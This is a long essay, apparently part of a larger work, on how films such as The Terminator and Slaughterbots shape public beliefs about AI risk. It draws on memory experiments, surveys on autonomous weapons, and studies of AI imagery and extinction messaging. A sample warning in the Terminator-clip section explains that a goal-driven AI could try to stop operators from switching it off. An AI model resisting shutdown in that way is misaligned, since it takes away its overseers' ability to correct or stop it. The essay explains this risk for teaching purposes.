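*Using popular films to enhance classroom learning* (Butler, Zaromb and colleagues, 2009) reports two experiments in which students read short, accurate texts on historical subjects and watched clips from films about them. The experiments involved 108 students in all, according to Live Science's *Students Recall More Hollywood than History*. The clips lasted five minutes, according to Jarrett's *Movies like Elizabeth I can help students learn history* (2009), and each included one fact that agreed with the text and one that contradicted it.

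*Historical movies help students learn*, from Washington University in St. Louis, lists the errors in the nine films. In *The Last Samurai*, American soldiers prepare the Japanese army to put down a rebellion, but Japan hired French advisers. *Glory* shows a Black regiment in the American Civil War as mostly former slaves from the South, though most of the recruits were free men from the North. In *Elizabeth*, the queen forces her chief adviser to retire, but he kept the job until he died.

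Before watching a clip, students got no warning, a general warning that the film might contain inaccuracies, or a specific warning that described the error and corrected it. Scientific American's *We're Only Human* summarizes the specific warning as "the film says this, but in fact it's that". A week later, the students answered questions about the texts.

Where film and text agreed, students who had seen the clip recalled about one and a half times as many facts as students who had only read the text. Students also found a text more interesting if they had seen a clip with it. But where the film contradicted the text, they gave the film's version between a third and half of the time, according to a summary by the psychologist Daniel Willingham that Another Think Coming's *DiigoNotes* (2010) reposted.

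The general warning had no effect. The specific warning worked, but accounts differ on how well. Butler said in the university's announcement that it "completely negated" the film's influence, and Jarrett writes that it eradicated the errors. Viadero (2009), in *The Pros and Cons of Teaching History Through Hollywood*, says only that fewer students kept the false version, and according to the paper's abstract, the warning "substantially reduced" the effect. The abstract is the safest guide, though both descriptions could be accurate, because a small remaining effect is hard to distinguish from none in a study of this size.

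These students had read the correct version, an advantage most filmgoers lack. Butler told Live Science that most Americans know nothing about some specialized topics beyond what they see at the movies. Many people who picture AI risk as Skynet probably also know the subject only from films, and they have seen far more than the five minutes the students watched.

### Forgetting where a fact came from

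Some students gave the film's false answer confidently, and some insisted that they had read it in the text. They remembered the claim but not where it came from, an error psychologists call source misattribution. Viewers may know while watching that "it's only a film," but that knowledge helps later only if they still remember that a particular idea came from the film.

This supports Yudkowsky's complaint about fictional evidence better than the single-word experiments he cited. But the students saw the film and read the text close together, and both covered the same subject, which makes them easy to confuse. Someone who has only seen rogue AI in movies has less factual material to confuse with the films, though news stories illustrated with the Terminator may make fact and fiction harder to tell apart.

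Psychologists knew that memory could go wrong in this way long before anyone tested it with films. *Benefits and Perils of Using Movies in Education* (Kuepper-Tetzel, 2016) describes a classic experiment by Elizabeth Loftus, in which people watched slides of a red Datsun that stopped at a stop sign and then hit a pedestrian. They then answered questions about the slides, and for some people one question mentioned a yield sign instead. When they later had to choose between two slides, 75 percent picked the right one if the question had been accurate, but only 41 percent did if it had mentioned the wrong sign. Guessing would have given about 50 percent, so the misleading question led people to the wrong answer rather than just making them unsure.

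Higham, Blank and Luna (2017) suggest an explanation in *Effects of Post-Warning Specificity on Memory Performance and Confidence*. People normally assume that their sources agree, so they accept the first familiar answer that comes to mind. They look for a second answer, and ask where each came from, only if they have reason to expect a conflict. Someone who has seen *Terminator 2* and also heard a good talk on AI risk may therefore remember both explanations of why a machine might attack people, but give the film's because it came to mind first.

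### Asking viewers to find the mistakes

History teachers often ask students to spot a film's errors as an exercise. *Positive and negative effects of monitoring popular films for historical inaccuracies* (Umanath, Butler and Marsh, 2012) reports two experiments that tested this. Students again studied accurate texts and watched clips that each contradicted the text once, but this time some were told to look for inaccuracies.

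The instructions didn't reduce the number of false facts that students picked up. According to Kuepper-Tetzel, students noticed only 35 percent of the errors, and they sometimes gave even those as answers later. In a *New York Times* essay, Zacks (2015) adds that students who watched for errors were if anything more likely to accept them, and that the clips distorted memory most in the students who found them most engaging. Telling students afterwards what the error was did help, so the exercise can work if the teacher also does this.

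Written stories have a similar effect. Marsh and Fazio found that warning readers about errors in fiction didn't stop them from relying on it. Easier stories, which should have left readers more attention for checking, didn't help either. Readers did better when they had to press a key each time they found an error, but they still picked up some false facts. Pressing a key may have helped because readers had to make a decision about each sentence, whereas a viewer who has agreed to watch for errors can easily get caught up in the plot.

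In *Using Fictional Sources in the Classroom*, Marsh, Butler and Umanath (2012) reviewed research on short stories and films and concluded that fiction teaches both accurate and inaccurate information. They concentrated on their own experiments, so the review doesn't independently confirm their findings.

A workshop on AI risk could easily use the same exercise, by showing a clip of Skynet and asking what the film gets wrong. People would probably mention the time travel and the androids. These mistakes do little harm, and one of skluug's readers found that listeners set them aside without much trouble. People would be less likely to mention the most important mistake, Skynet's self-awareness, because someone who believes a machine must become self-aware before it is dangerous won't see an error there.

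### What counts as a specific warning

Other psychologists have compared general and specific warnings without using films, though they used the word "specific" to mean different things. Higham and colleagues showed people slides of a murder scene and then gave them written accounts containing false details. Guo, Swire-Thompson and Hu (2025), in *Specific media literacy tips improve AI-generated visual misinformation discernment*, asked 1,012 Americans to judge 40 headlines, half of them false and illustrated with AI-generated pictures. *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* examined why people keep relying on retracted claims.

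| Study | General warning | Specific warning | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Butler and colleagues | Films can be inaccurate | Names the error and corrects it | Only the specific warning helped |
| Higham and colleagues | The accounts contained errors | Marks which test questions the errors affect | Only the specific warning removed the effect |
| Guo and colleagues | Be skeptical, notice your feelings, check images | Look for odd details, garbled text and blurred backgrounds | Both lowered belief in false headlines |
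| *Explicit warnings* | People don't always check facts before publishing them | Explains how retracted claims go on influencing people | The specific warning helped more, but neither removed the effect |

Only Butler's kind of warning identifies what is false and gives the correct information. Higham's warning is impressive but hard to use outside a laboratory, because it puts a red label on each risky question just before people answer it, and questions have no such labels when a friend asks whether AI is dangerous.

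The general tips in the headline experiment mostly made people doubt all headlines a little more, including true ones. The film experiments don't show this drawback of general warnings. On a scale from 0 to 10, people without any tips rated their belief in the false headlines at 4.35 on average. General tips lowered that to 3.84 and specific tips to 3.62, reductions of 0.38 and 0.55 standard deviations. The difference between the two reductions could be due to chance. Both kinds of tips also lowered belief in the true headlines, from 4.90 to about 4.4. Only people who had read the specific tips became better at telling true headlines from false ones, and the improvement was small.

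For a film about AI, a warning that creates this kind of extra doubt could be worse than no warning. *The Terminator* gets some things right, such as a machine that acts because people are about to switch it off. A viewer who hears "this is only a film" may dismiss that idea along with the androids.

The evidence that specific warnings work better than general ones is mixed. Blank and Launay (2014), in *How to protect eyewitness memory against the misinformation effect*, combined 25 papers on warnings given just before a memory test. Without a warning, people who had encountered a false detail gave or accepted it 42 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for those who hadn't. With a warning, the figures were 29 and 20 percent, so the gap shrank from about 25 points to 9. More specific warnings weren't significantly better than vague ones, though Guo and colleagues mistakenly cite the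 meta-analysis as showing that they were. Blank and Launay thought they might have had too few studies to detect a difference, because only two of the papers used warnings that named the false detail.

Timing may explain part of the disagreement. Butler's students heard the specific warning before the clip, so they could recognize the error when it appeared. A general warning before the clip helps only viewers who can find the error themselves, and most can't. The people in Blank and Launay's studies were warned after the false detail had entered their memory, so they could only try harder to recall the original. Most people who discuss AI risk are in the second situation because they saw *The Terminator* years ago.

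### Stating a false belief in order to correct it

Teachers can also correct mistakes that students bring to class. A refutation text states a false belief that readers probably hold, says it is false and gives the correct version, usually with an explanation. *The effectiveness of refutation text in confronting scientific misconceptions* (Danielson, Jacobson and colleagues, 2024) combined 76 studies with 10,265 participants. Refutation texts raised accurate beliefs by 0.37 standard deviations and lowered inaccurate ones by 0.38, compared with other texts on the same content. That would put the average reader of a refutation text ahead of about 64 percent of those who read an ordinary one.

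This benefit is modest, but it comes only from the way the text presents its content. The meta-analysis found no sign that repeating a false belief commonly strengthens it, as some people worry it will. However, results varied a good deal. Danielson and colleagues estimate that the effect on accurate beliefs in a new study could lie between −0.53 and 1.26, so some refutation texts may do worse than ordinary ones. *Refuting misconceptions in medical physiology* found no significant advantage among medical students, but *An extended refutation text and funny videos reduce notorious p-value misconceptions* reports success with a lesson for psychology students that takes less than 15 minutes.

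Refutation texts had no significant effect on people's attitudes or emotions, though only seven studies measured each. If the same is true of AI, a good correction could improve people's understanding of the risk without changing how much they worry or which policies they support.

Corrections may also wear off. *An Attempt to Correct Erroneous Ideas Among Teacher Education Students* describes an earlier experiment with working teachers, in which refutation texts corrected false ideas about education at first, but the effects disappeared within a month. The teachers also remained just as willing to use methods based on those ideas. The film experiments tested memory after only a week, and Butler told Live Science that people might eventually forget the warning and keep the false information.

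Misinformation usually keeps some influence even after an effective correction. *Debunking*, a meta-analysis with 6,878 participants, found that corrections had large effects, between 1.14 and 1.33 standard deviations, but that the misinformation's remaining influence was also large, between 0.75 and 1.06. It persisted more strongly when people had come up with their own reasons to believe it. Fans who have worked out their own explanations for why Skynet hates humanity may therefore be harder to correct than people who barely remember the film.

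### A warning for a Terminator clip

None of these experiments used a film about AI, so applying them to *The Terminator* is an extrapolation. Suppose that a speaker wants to show the scene in *Terminator 2* in which the reprogrammed android explains how the war starts. The speaker could say "this is only a film", which is true and probably useless. A specific warning might go like this:

> In this scene, Skynet attacks after it becomes self-aware. This wrongly suggests that an AI must be conscious to be dangerous. It needs only a goal and the ability to act on it. If people are about to switch it off, it could have a reason to stop them, because it can't reach its goal once it is off. The part to watch closely is when the operators try to pull the plug.

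The warning addresses a belief about real AI as well as a detail of the film, because viewers who hear only that Skynet's awakening is fictional may agree and still expect a real AI to need one. The warning also gives Skynet a different motive, since removing self-awareness leaves its actions unexplained. In *Explicit warnings*, adding a plausible alternative explanation to a specific warning reduced the influence of a retracted claim more than the warning alone did, but didn't eliminate it. The warning's last sentence tells viewers which part of the scene to keep, so that they don't become skeptical of all of it.

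The speaker could also explain that scriptwriters like an awakening because it gives the story a turning point, though the evidence that this kind of explanation helps is mixed. Blank and Launay found that warnings worked best when they explained why the false details were there, but that finding rests on only three papers. In the experiment with working teachers, discrediting the source of a false idea had no added benefit.

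An audience that already knows the film needs the correction whether or not the speaker shows the clip. If the speaker does show it, the experiments support warning the audience about the error beforehand, and Umanath's results suggest naming it again afterwards. A reminder some weeks later might also help, though speakers rarely get the chance to give one.

The warning could be less effective for AI films than for history films. The nationality of the military advisers in *The Last Samurai* is an isolated fact, and the plot would be much the same if they were French. Skynet's self-awareness, however, is part of the reason the war happens, so a viewer who remembers the plot will tend to remember the error too. Experts also disagree about how real AI systems would behave, so the warning is limited to the claim that an AI "could have a reason" to resist, which follows from having a goal.

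A warning about consciousness probably won't correct the idea that people could win a gun battle against a superintelligence, so that idea needs its own warning. Each warning takes about half a minute. Correcting every misleading detail in a short clip might take longer than showing it, in which case the speaker would do better to choose a different scene.

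## The campaign against killer robots and the effect of film references

The history-film experiments tested what people remember, so they can't show whether a film changes which laws people want. Political scientists have studied that question in the dispute over autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person choosing each one. In April 2013 Human Rights Watch and other organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that asks governments to ban such weapons before armies adopt them.

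A drone that finds and kills the people its commander wants dead is an autonomous weapon working as intended, not a rogue AI. The campaign's objections to such weapons are mostly legal and moral. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who helped start the opposition, doubted that machines could tell soldiers from civilians. Others ask who would be responsible for a machine's mistakes, or fear that governments with such weapons will go to war more readily. We can therefore learn from the dispute how film references affect worry and support for a policy, but little about whether people understand misalignment.

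### The charge of scaremongering

When experts met at the United Nations in Geneva in May 2014 to discuss autonomous weapons, the *Wall Street Journal* ran the headline "Judgment Day for Killer Robots" with a still from *RoboCop*. Reuters used a picture from *The Terminator*. Some critics blamed the campaigners as well as the press. Gregory McNeal had already accused the campaigners of "scare tactics" in *Forbes*, and Ronald Arkin, a roboticist who defends such weapons, complained in Geneva of "pathos" and "hype". The political scientist Charli Carpenter replied to these critics in Good Authority's *The SkyNet factor* (2014).

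Critics of the campaign assume that the name "killer robots" reminds people of films and so frightens them into backing a ban they would otherwise reject. Opponents of a pause in AI development, or of licences for AI companies, can make the same accusation, so it matters whether it is true.

Carpenter's answer is partly about timing. Journalists were already comparing military robots to *The Terminator* and *Battlestar Galactica* in 2007. When a network of worried scientists and philosophers asked disarmament organisations for help, the organisations refused because they feared that, given the hype, people would dismiss the subject as science fiction. They didn't launch their campaign until 2013. The films therefore seem to have held the campaign back at first, which is the kind of damage Piper complained of.

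The campaigners then adopted the phrase "killer robots", which had previously put them off. Marc Garlasco, a veteran of disarmament campaigns, told Carpenter that science fiction is "the elephant in the room" if nobody mentions it, and that speakers do better to mention it briefly and then turn to the real world. Campaigners put "killer robots" in the titles of press releases, but talked to governments about "fully autonomous weapons" and "meaningful human control". Their mascot was a friendly robot called David Wreckham. According to Mary Wareham, the campaign's coordinator, they said in their first press release that they were not talking about the Terminator.

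Carpenter also interviewed leading advocates at length and observed key campaign events for *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016), an article on how science fiction and global policy making relate. Her blog post *Friday Nerd Blegging* suggests that silly film comparisons can make an ugly argument less tense, and that people who see the stakes very differently can still enjoy being nerds together. Film references can help in this way even if they don't explain anything or frighten anyone.

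Carpenter argues in Good Authority that the campaigners were responding to real developments in military robotics, not to films. The campaigners' own statements are limited evidence for this, because people accused of scaremongering have a reason to play down the influence of films. They didn't avoid films entirely. Carpenter's sources include a piece Wareham wrote for the campaign's website in 2014, "Robocop Hits the Right Messages". By Carpenter's account, the speakers who mentioned science fiction in Geneva were defenders of the weapons who wanted to make the coalition's arguments look like hype.

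### What the name does to public opinion

Carpenter tested the name in 2013, in a YouGov survey of 1,000 Americans that she described on Duck of Minerva, a blog about world politics. Half the respondents read a question about robotic weapons, and the other half read one about "lethal robots". A second question referred to either a campaign to ban fully autonomous weapons or the "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots". Most people opposed the weapons and supported a ban campaign, and the wording made almost no difference.

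One reader of the blog had expected the phrase to make a serious subject sound like a comic book, the opposite of what McNeal feared. Carpenter replied that she had wanted to test both possibilities and had found little sign of either. But the name could frighten some respondents and make others laugh, which might leave the average almost unchanged. The survey could also have missed a small effect, because with 500 people in each group, a gap of less than about six percentage points could easily be due to chance.

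Carpenter and her colleague Kevin Young published a fuller analysis in 2018 and explained it in Good Authority. They had asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which popular science-fiction films and series they had seen from a list. Half answered this question before the ones about autonomous weapons, so that the titles would prime them, and the other half answered it afterwards.

| Comparison | What put people in each group | Result |
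|---|---|---|
| "Killer robots" or "autonomous weapons" | Chance | No significant difference |
| Film question first or last | Chance | No significant difference overall |
| Many science-fiction films seen or few | People's own viewing habits | Heavy viewers more opposed |
| Film question first or last, among heavy viewers | Chance | More opposed with the film question first |

The result for viewing habits is a correlation, because people chose for themselves how much science fiction to watch. Those who watched a lot may differ from everyone else in age, politics or interest in technology, and some may have enjoyed the films because they already disliked the idea of armed robots. Statistical adjustments can account only for differences that the researchers measured. Surveys about AI in general have the same problem, including some in which people connect their fears to films.

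Chance decided who saw the film titles first, so the two halves of the sample should have been alike in everything else, including traits nobody measured. A reliable difference in their answers would therefore have to come from the order of the questions. The same is true among the heavy viewers, who were more opposed when the titles came first. But the experiment can't show that the films made these people easier to prime, because heavy viewers may have had some other trait that made them react more strongly.

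The result for heavy viewers calls for caution for another reason. In 2014 Carpenter reported that neither seeing the films nor the order of the questions had a significant effect in the 2013 survey. The 2018 analysis has the same design and sample size, so it probably uses the same answers. The two findings don't strictly conflict, because the later one concerns people who had seen a lot of science fiction, while the earlier article emphasized whether people had seen *The Terminator*. But looking at smaller groups after finding nothing in the whole sample gives a researcher more chances to find a pattern by luck. To check the result, somebody would need to repeat the survey with the prediction about heavy viewers written down in advance.

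Young and Carpenter conclude that the name "killer robots" is unlikely to explain why so many Americans oppose the weapons, and their survey supports this. They also argue, based partly on respondents' written reasons, that the opposition comes from legitimate fears about the weapons rather than from films. Opponents mostly named moral principles, such as the need for human judgment and accountability, and only a few mentioned science fiction. Carpenter reports in another article for Good Authority that supporters wrote mainly about national self-interest, especially protecting "our troops".

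These written reasons are weaker evidence than they look. A survey respondent could get a fear from *The Terminator*, forget its source, as some of Butler's students did with facts from history films, and defend it with a good moral argument. The film's influence would not make the argument any worse, but researchers could not detect that influence from the answer.

Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who writes about autonomous weapons, wonders in his book whether people would fear such weapons at all if James Cameron had never made the *Terminator* films (quoted by the Estonian think tank ICDS, 2018). No survey of Americans can settle this, because even people who have never seen the films know roughly what a Terminator is. Carpenter doubts that films are the main cause. She points out in *Beyond Robopocalypticism* (2013) that Hollywood has told many kinds of stories about lethal robots,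 and suspects that people repeat the uprising story because they already worry about machines that kill. Bode and colleagues (2024) note in *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence* that researchers still know relatively little about whether stories about AI influence the public, and that studies generally look at one country at a time.

### Horowitz and the public conscience

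The political scientist Michael Horowitz objected to treating public opposition as settled. He asked some Americans for their opinion of autonomous weapons without giving them any context, while others first read that the weapons would protect American troops or work better than the alternatives. Support rose when the weapons seemed more necessary. In *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016), Horowitz explains that most people know little about the subject, so their opinions depend on the context that politicians and campaigners supply.

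Human Rights Watch had appealed to the Martens Clause, a passage in the 1899 Hague Convention that refers to the "dictates of the public conscience" where the laws of war have gaps. If most people find a weapon abhorrent, campaigners can argue that the clause counts against it. Horowitz thought it was too early to make that argument about autonomous weapons, because opinion could still change.

Carpenter replied on Duck of Minerva that Horowitz had given people reasons to like the weapons but none to dislike them, such as the possibility of robots going haywire or killing civilians. She also argued that he had measured when people will set their conscience aside for practical reasons, rather than the conscience itself. She preferred to ask a neutral question and let people explain their answers. Without added context, 48 percent of Horowitz's respondents opposed the weapons, 38 percent supported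 them and 15 percent were unsure. Carpenter took this as support for her own finding.

Horowitz answered that he had left out scenarios in which the weapons performed worse because Carpenter had already shown that people start out opposed. He wanted to see whether they would stay opposed after hearing favorable information about the weapons. He added that no question is fully neutral, since someone who hates all weapons will oppose autonomous ones whatever they think of autonomy. Carpenter replied that she objected to his conclusion about the public conscience, not to survey experiments.

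Horowitz and Carpenter were largely arguing about different things. Horowitz showed that public opinion can change, and Carpenter is right that changing it by citing military advantages is little evidence of what people find morally acceptable. Later work has not fully settled how much context matters. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* notes that American experiments often use terrorists as the targets, which may inflate support.

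Telling people what the weapons could do changed their answers, but calling them killer robots had no detectable effect. Hou and colleagues found something similar with AI, where a text about the dangers made a substantial difference but humanlike wording did not. A communicator who wants to influence support can probably gain more by choosing which facts to present than by using or avoiding a film name. Pictures of Skynet, which other experiments have tested, might work differently from words.

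### The "Terminator conundrum"

The film also comes up in military discussions of AI. *How science-fiction tropes shape military AI* (Reynolds, 2023) describes how General Paul Selva, then the second-highest-ranking officer in the American military, spoke in 2016 of a "Terminator conundrum". Selva asked what would happen when an AI-controlled machine could kill, how people would know what was in its mind, and what America's adversaries would do with the technology.

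Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defence, asked how the United States should respond if its competitors "go to Terminators" that make decisions faster, even if the decisions are bad. The same film can support a campaigner's argument that nobody should build such machines or a defence official's argument that America needs them. Yglesias liked the third *Terminator* film for showing this rivalry, but someone who takes only the rivalry from it may conclude that it is sensible to build Skynet first.

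Reynolds worries that talk of Terminators encourages people to imagine that "they" have the machines and "we" do not, and to see faster development as the way to be safe. Such talk also draws attention away from less dramatic uses of AI that already affect who lives and dies. The technology company Palantir, for example, has said that its software informs targeting decisions in Ukraine, but a program that sorts data would not remind people of the Terminator.

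The criticism is reasonable, but the quotations only show how officials talked. Both men had ordinary strategic reasons to think about what rival armies might build, and they might have wanted the same policies even if they had never heard of the film.

### Slaughterbots

In 2017 the campaign's supporters made their own short drama, *Slaughterbots*, with help from Stuart Russell. In the film, tiny drones find a person, fly up to the person's head and set off an explosive charge. Militaries build the drones, terrorists get hold of them, and mass killings follow around the world.

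*Slaughterbots* uses small drones, which avoids several of the misconceptions that *The Terminator* encourages. The drones don't look human, never become self-aware and don't hate anyone. They are frightening because they are cheap and numerous, and viewers can't reassure themselves by imagining a gun battle that people would win. But the drones do what the people who launch them want, so the film illustrates misuse rather than misalignment. A viewer could learn from it why autonomous weapons are dangerous and still have no idea why an AI might act against its makers.

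Scharre criticized the film within weeks. As CNAS (2017), the think tank where he worked, reports, he thought its slick production helped to "gloss over its leaps of logic". Mind Matters (2018) quotes the assumptions he objected to:

- Governments will mass-produce tiny lethal drones as weapons of mass destruction.
- There will be no effective defence against them.
- Governments won't be able to keep them away from terrorists.
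- Terrorists will be able to launch large, coordinated attacks.

Scharre called the film's four assumptions questionable at best and "completely fanciful" at worst. His criticism resembles Yudkowsky's complaint about detail in fiction. The film presents the assumptions as a single story, so nothing prompts viewers to consider them separately.

Russell and his co-authors replied point by point. In passages that the blog post *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018) quotes, they argue that an arms race in autonomous weapons would shift power from states, which treaties and trade restrain, to groups without such restraints. They still found it plausible that the weapons could become "scalable weapons of mass destruction", meaning that an attacker could kill more people by launching more drones. They also thought history contradicted Scharre's claim that a ban would fail or do harm. Their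 position is weaker than the film's plot, since autonomous weapons could be a serious danger even if terrorists never carried out the attacks it shows.

In a second article, Scharre accepted that the two sides agreed on what was technically feasible. He wrote that they disagreed at least as much about politics and how institutions react to technology (quoted in CNAS, 2018). In *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons*, Scharre (2018) also mentions that several non-state armed groups had launched mass drone attacks in the previous few weeks. These attacks make the fourth assumption seem less fanciful, though the attacks in the film are far larger.

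*Slaughterbots* at least got its critics to argue about drones, defences and terrorists, which a treaty would have to deal with. There seems to be no published experiment on how the film affected ordinary viewers, so nobody knows whether it left them better informed, more worried or keener on a ban than a plain factual talk would have.

Halfway through a United Nations review conference in Geneva in November 2026, 98 states supported a legally binding agreement on autonomous weapons, according to *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* (Stop Killer Robots). *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (JURIST, 2026) reports that opposition from the United States and Russia prevented a mandate to negotiate one. Experts will continue drafting rules until 2028 and recommend whether to make them binding, according to the Japanese news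 report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

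## Skynet pictures and extinction warnings in opinion experiments

Pictures of the Terminator are common in articles about AI risk. Yudkowsky, Soares and the Future of Life Institute's team all complained that every such article came with one, which is an exaggeration. Chubb and Çetin (2022) recall in *We need better AI imagery for better science communication* that when a Google employee claimed the company's AI system LaMDA was sentient, the press illustrated the story with pictures of robot uprisings, most often showing the Terminator. AIhub, a website about AI research, describes similar stock pictures in coverage of military AI, with metallic robots that hold weapons, press nuclear buttons or march like soldiers.

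Critics say such pictures misinform and frighten people. In the Reuters Institute's *What's wrong with the robots?*, an Oxford researcher remarks that nobody would put a pear at the top of an article about apples, yet articles about language models carry pictures of robots. A 2020 experiment tested whether the pictures turn people against AI, which is closer to the claim that they frighten people.

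### Four texts and four sets of pictures

Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, surveyed 1,936 American adults in March 2020. Everyone read a short definition of AI, and chance decided which text came with it. Some people read that AI could make people safer and solve many of the world's problems. Others read that it brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity". The rest read both texts or neither. Chance also decided which pictures they saw:

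- none
- an Amazon Echo speaker and the Siri logo
- two real personal robots that looked mildly human
- the Skynet logo, a Terminator and Ultron, the robot villain of an *Avengers* film

This made sixteen combinations, with about 120 people in each. Everyone then said whether they supported developing AI, funding AI research with public money, and banning AI altogether. The researchers averaged the answers into a score from 0 (strongly against AI) to 4 (strongly in favour).

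The pictures made no significant difference by themselves. Roughly 480 people saw each set, so the experiment could have missed a gap of less than about 0.1 points, but probably not a large one. The texts had a small effect. People who read only the hopeful text averaged 2.59, and people who read only the alarming one averaged 2.41, a difference of 0.17 standard deviations. Neither group differed significantly from people who read no text, who averaged 2.50. (The paper also gives an overall average of 2.65, which is higher than the average for any of the four texts, so at least one of its figures is wrong or comes from a different calculation.)

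The effect of a picture also depended on the text beside it. Support was highest, at 2.70, among people who saw the Echo and Siri with the hopeful text, and lowest, at 2.22, among those who saw the film villains with the alarming text. Bingaman and colleagues suggest that people may not know what to conclude from a picture of Skynet alone, and that a text with a similar message helps them interpret it. If so, the picture could matter most in articles about AI risk, where the text is already alarming. The finding that pictures had no effect by themselves is an average over all four texts, so it doesn't rule out an effect when a picture of the Terminator appears beside a warning about extinction.

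The gap between 2.70 and 2.22 exaggerates the picture's effect. The two groups saw different texts as well as different pictures, and they had the highest and lowest averages of the sixteen groups, so luck probably accounts for part of the gap. The interaction between text and picture explained only about 1 percent of the variation in people's scores.

The survey took place more than two years before the release of ChatGPT, when far fewer people had used an AI system that could hold a conversation. It measured opinions immediately after people saw the pictures once. Most of them presumably already knew the Terminator, so the picture could only remind them of it. The definition of AI given to everyone may also have weakened the comparison, because it included a description people sometimes use, computers "being able to think for themselves", which is close to the idea in the films. Carpenter's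 test of the name "killer robots" also showed no detectable effect on average.

The questions also measured only support for AI. Nobody had to say whether a dangerous AI needs a body or consciousness, so the experiment can't show whether the pictures misinform people.

### Pictures without robots

Better Images of AI (2023), a non-profit collaboration, makes and collects alternatives to the usual pictures of AI. It objects that pictures of sentient robots hide the people who develop AI, and that comparing machine and human intelligence creates unrealistic expectations. *A Guide for Users and Creators* (Better Images of AI, 2023) lists clichés such as glowing brains, too much blue, the Terminator, and Michelangelo's *Creation of Adam* with a robot hand. It recommends pictures that are specific to the technology or effect under discussion. Workshop participants had trouble finding pictures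 that involve people, suit children or show what AI is like now.

The researcher in the Reuters Institute interview doesn't blame newsrooms for using pictures of robots, because most rely on stock photos and the stock libraries offer little else. AI4Media, a European research network, tried to increase the supply of alternatives by commissioning three artists and inviting others to contribute. This produced 14 pictures about human labour, power and the extraction of resources, which anyone can now use for free from the Better Images of AI library.

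Such pictures suit articles about AI's present effects better than articles about rogue AI. A picture of the workers behind an AI system doesn't explain why the system might resist being switched off. To illustrate the attack on Hugging Face, an editor following the guide's advice could use a photograph of servers or an extract from the agents' message board. Both would be accurate but less likely to make anyone stop and read.

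Replacing the Terminator with a friendlier picture may also influence readers. In Bingaman's experiment, support for AI was highest among people who saw everyday devices beside the hopeful text, so a picture of a smart speaker isn't necessarily a neutral choice. The most useful test of alternative pictures would be to give people the same article with different pictures and ask them how the system works.

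### Whether extinction warnings distract people

Other critics object to the extinction warning itself, whether or not a robot picture accompanies it. In 2023 a *Nature* editorial called for an end to talk of an AI doomsday when AI already poses risks. *Big bang, low bar*, a response to the editorial, quotes its claim that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". If attention to extinction reduces concern about present harms such as biased decisions and misinformation, warning people about it does some damage even if the warning is accurate.

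Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people, mostly Americans, between February and June 2024. People read five headlines with their opening lines, either all about AI as a threat to humanity, all about its present harms or all about its benefits. A comparison group read none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style wouldn't affect the results.

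The table shows how the extinction headlines changed people's ratings. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 predictions in advance, so many that some would come true by chance, and they corrected for this. "Unclear" means the change could still be due to chance after the correction.

| What people rated | First test | Repeat in June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI can cause a catastrophe (1–5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
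| AI can cause present harms (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12, unclear |
| Present harms are likely (1–10) | +0.36, unclear | +0.07, unclear |
| Present harms would have a big impact (1–10) | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, unclear |

The headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, though this was less clear when the repeat also used a 10-point scale. Only one result fits the claim that extinction warnings distract people from present harms. In the May experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower, but this difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after the correction and didn't recur in the larger June experiment. The article's title therefore slightly overstates the findings. Hoes and Gilardi repeat its claim in their introduction and discussion, but their results support only their more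 cautious conclusion that there is no consistent evidence of distraction.

People also considered present harms more likely than extinction, whatever they had read. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi says public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'". That is advice rather than a finding, but the experiments suggest that ordinary readers can worry about both present harms and extinction.

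People can fear extinction and biased software at the same time, but institutions might still have to choose between them. A parliament, for example, may have time for only one AI bill in a given year. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* points out that the experiments don't show what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators.

### Messages about jobs, children and extinction

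Making people more concerned doesn't necessarily make them act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* reports an October 2025 survey in which the Seismic Foundation and two partner organisations asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to do something, such as sign a petition or contact a representative. The researchers wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, each of which showed four messages at random and asked for the most and the least persuasive.

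Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction scored modestly, and those about inequality, mental health and extinction did worse. Extinction came last overall and last or second to last in most population groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth of the six.

This method forces people to choose between messages, so it ranks them well but can't show how persuasive each one is. Even if all 18 had been highly persuasive, one would still have come last. People also only said what would move them to act, and the researchers didn't check whether they did. The result for jobs is particularly uncertain because people in focus groups cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely saw them as a reason for political action. They often thought it was up to them to retrain.

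The researchers want a public movement that demands regulation of AI, and they accept that AI could cause human extinction. They plan to mobilize people over everyday harms, then use the public pressure to get safety tests, independent audits and liability rules that would also reduce the catastrophic risks. They say early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, so the poor score for extinction can't have pleased them. But the test result supports the strategy they recommend, and their earlier surveys had already pointed to jobs and relationships as the best themes.

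Their plan could succeed without teaching anyone what misalignment is. A parent may sign a petition about chatbots and children and still think that rogue AI exists only in films. The researchers also admit that a campaign about everyday harms might lead only to shallow measures, such as age limits for chatbots, which would do little about rogue AI.

They write that *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* gave the public familiar reference points and help people understand catastrophic risks, but also make an AI takeover seem to belong with superhero villains. Their test compared written messages on the six themes, so it provides no evidence for these claims about films.

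### What a longer text can change

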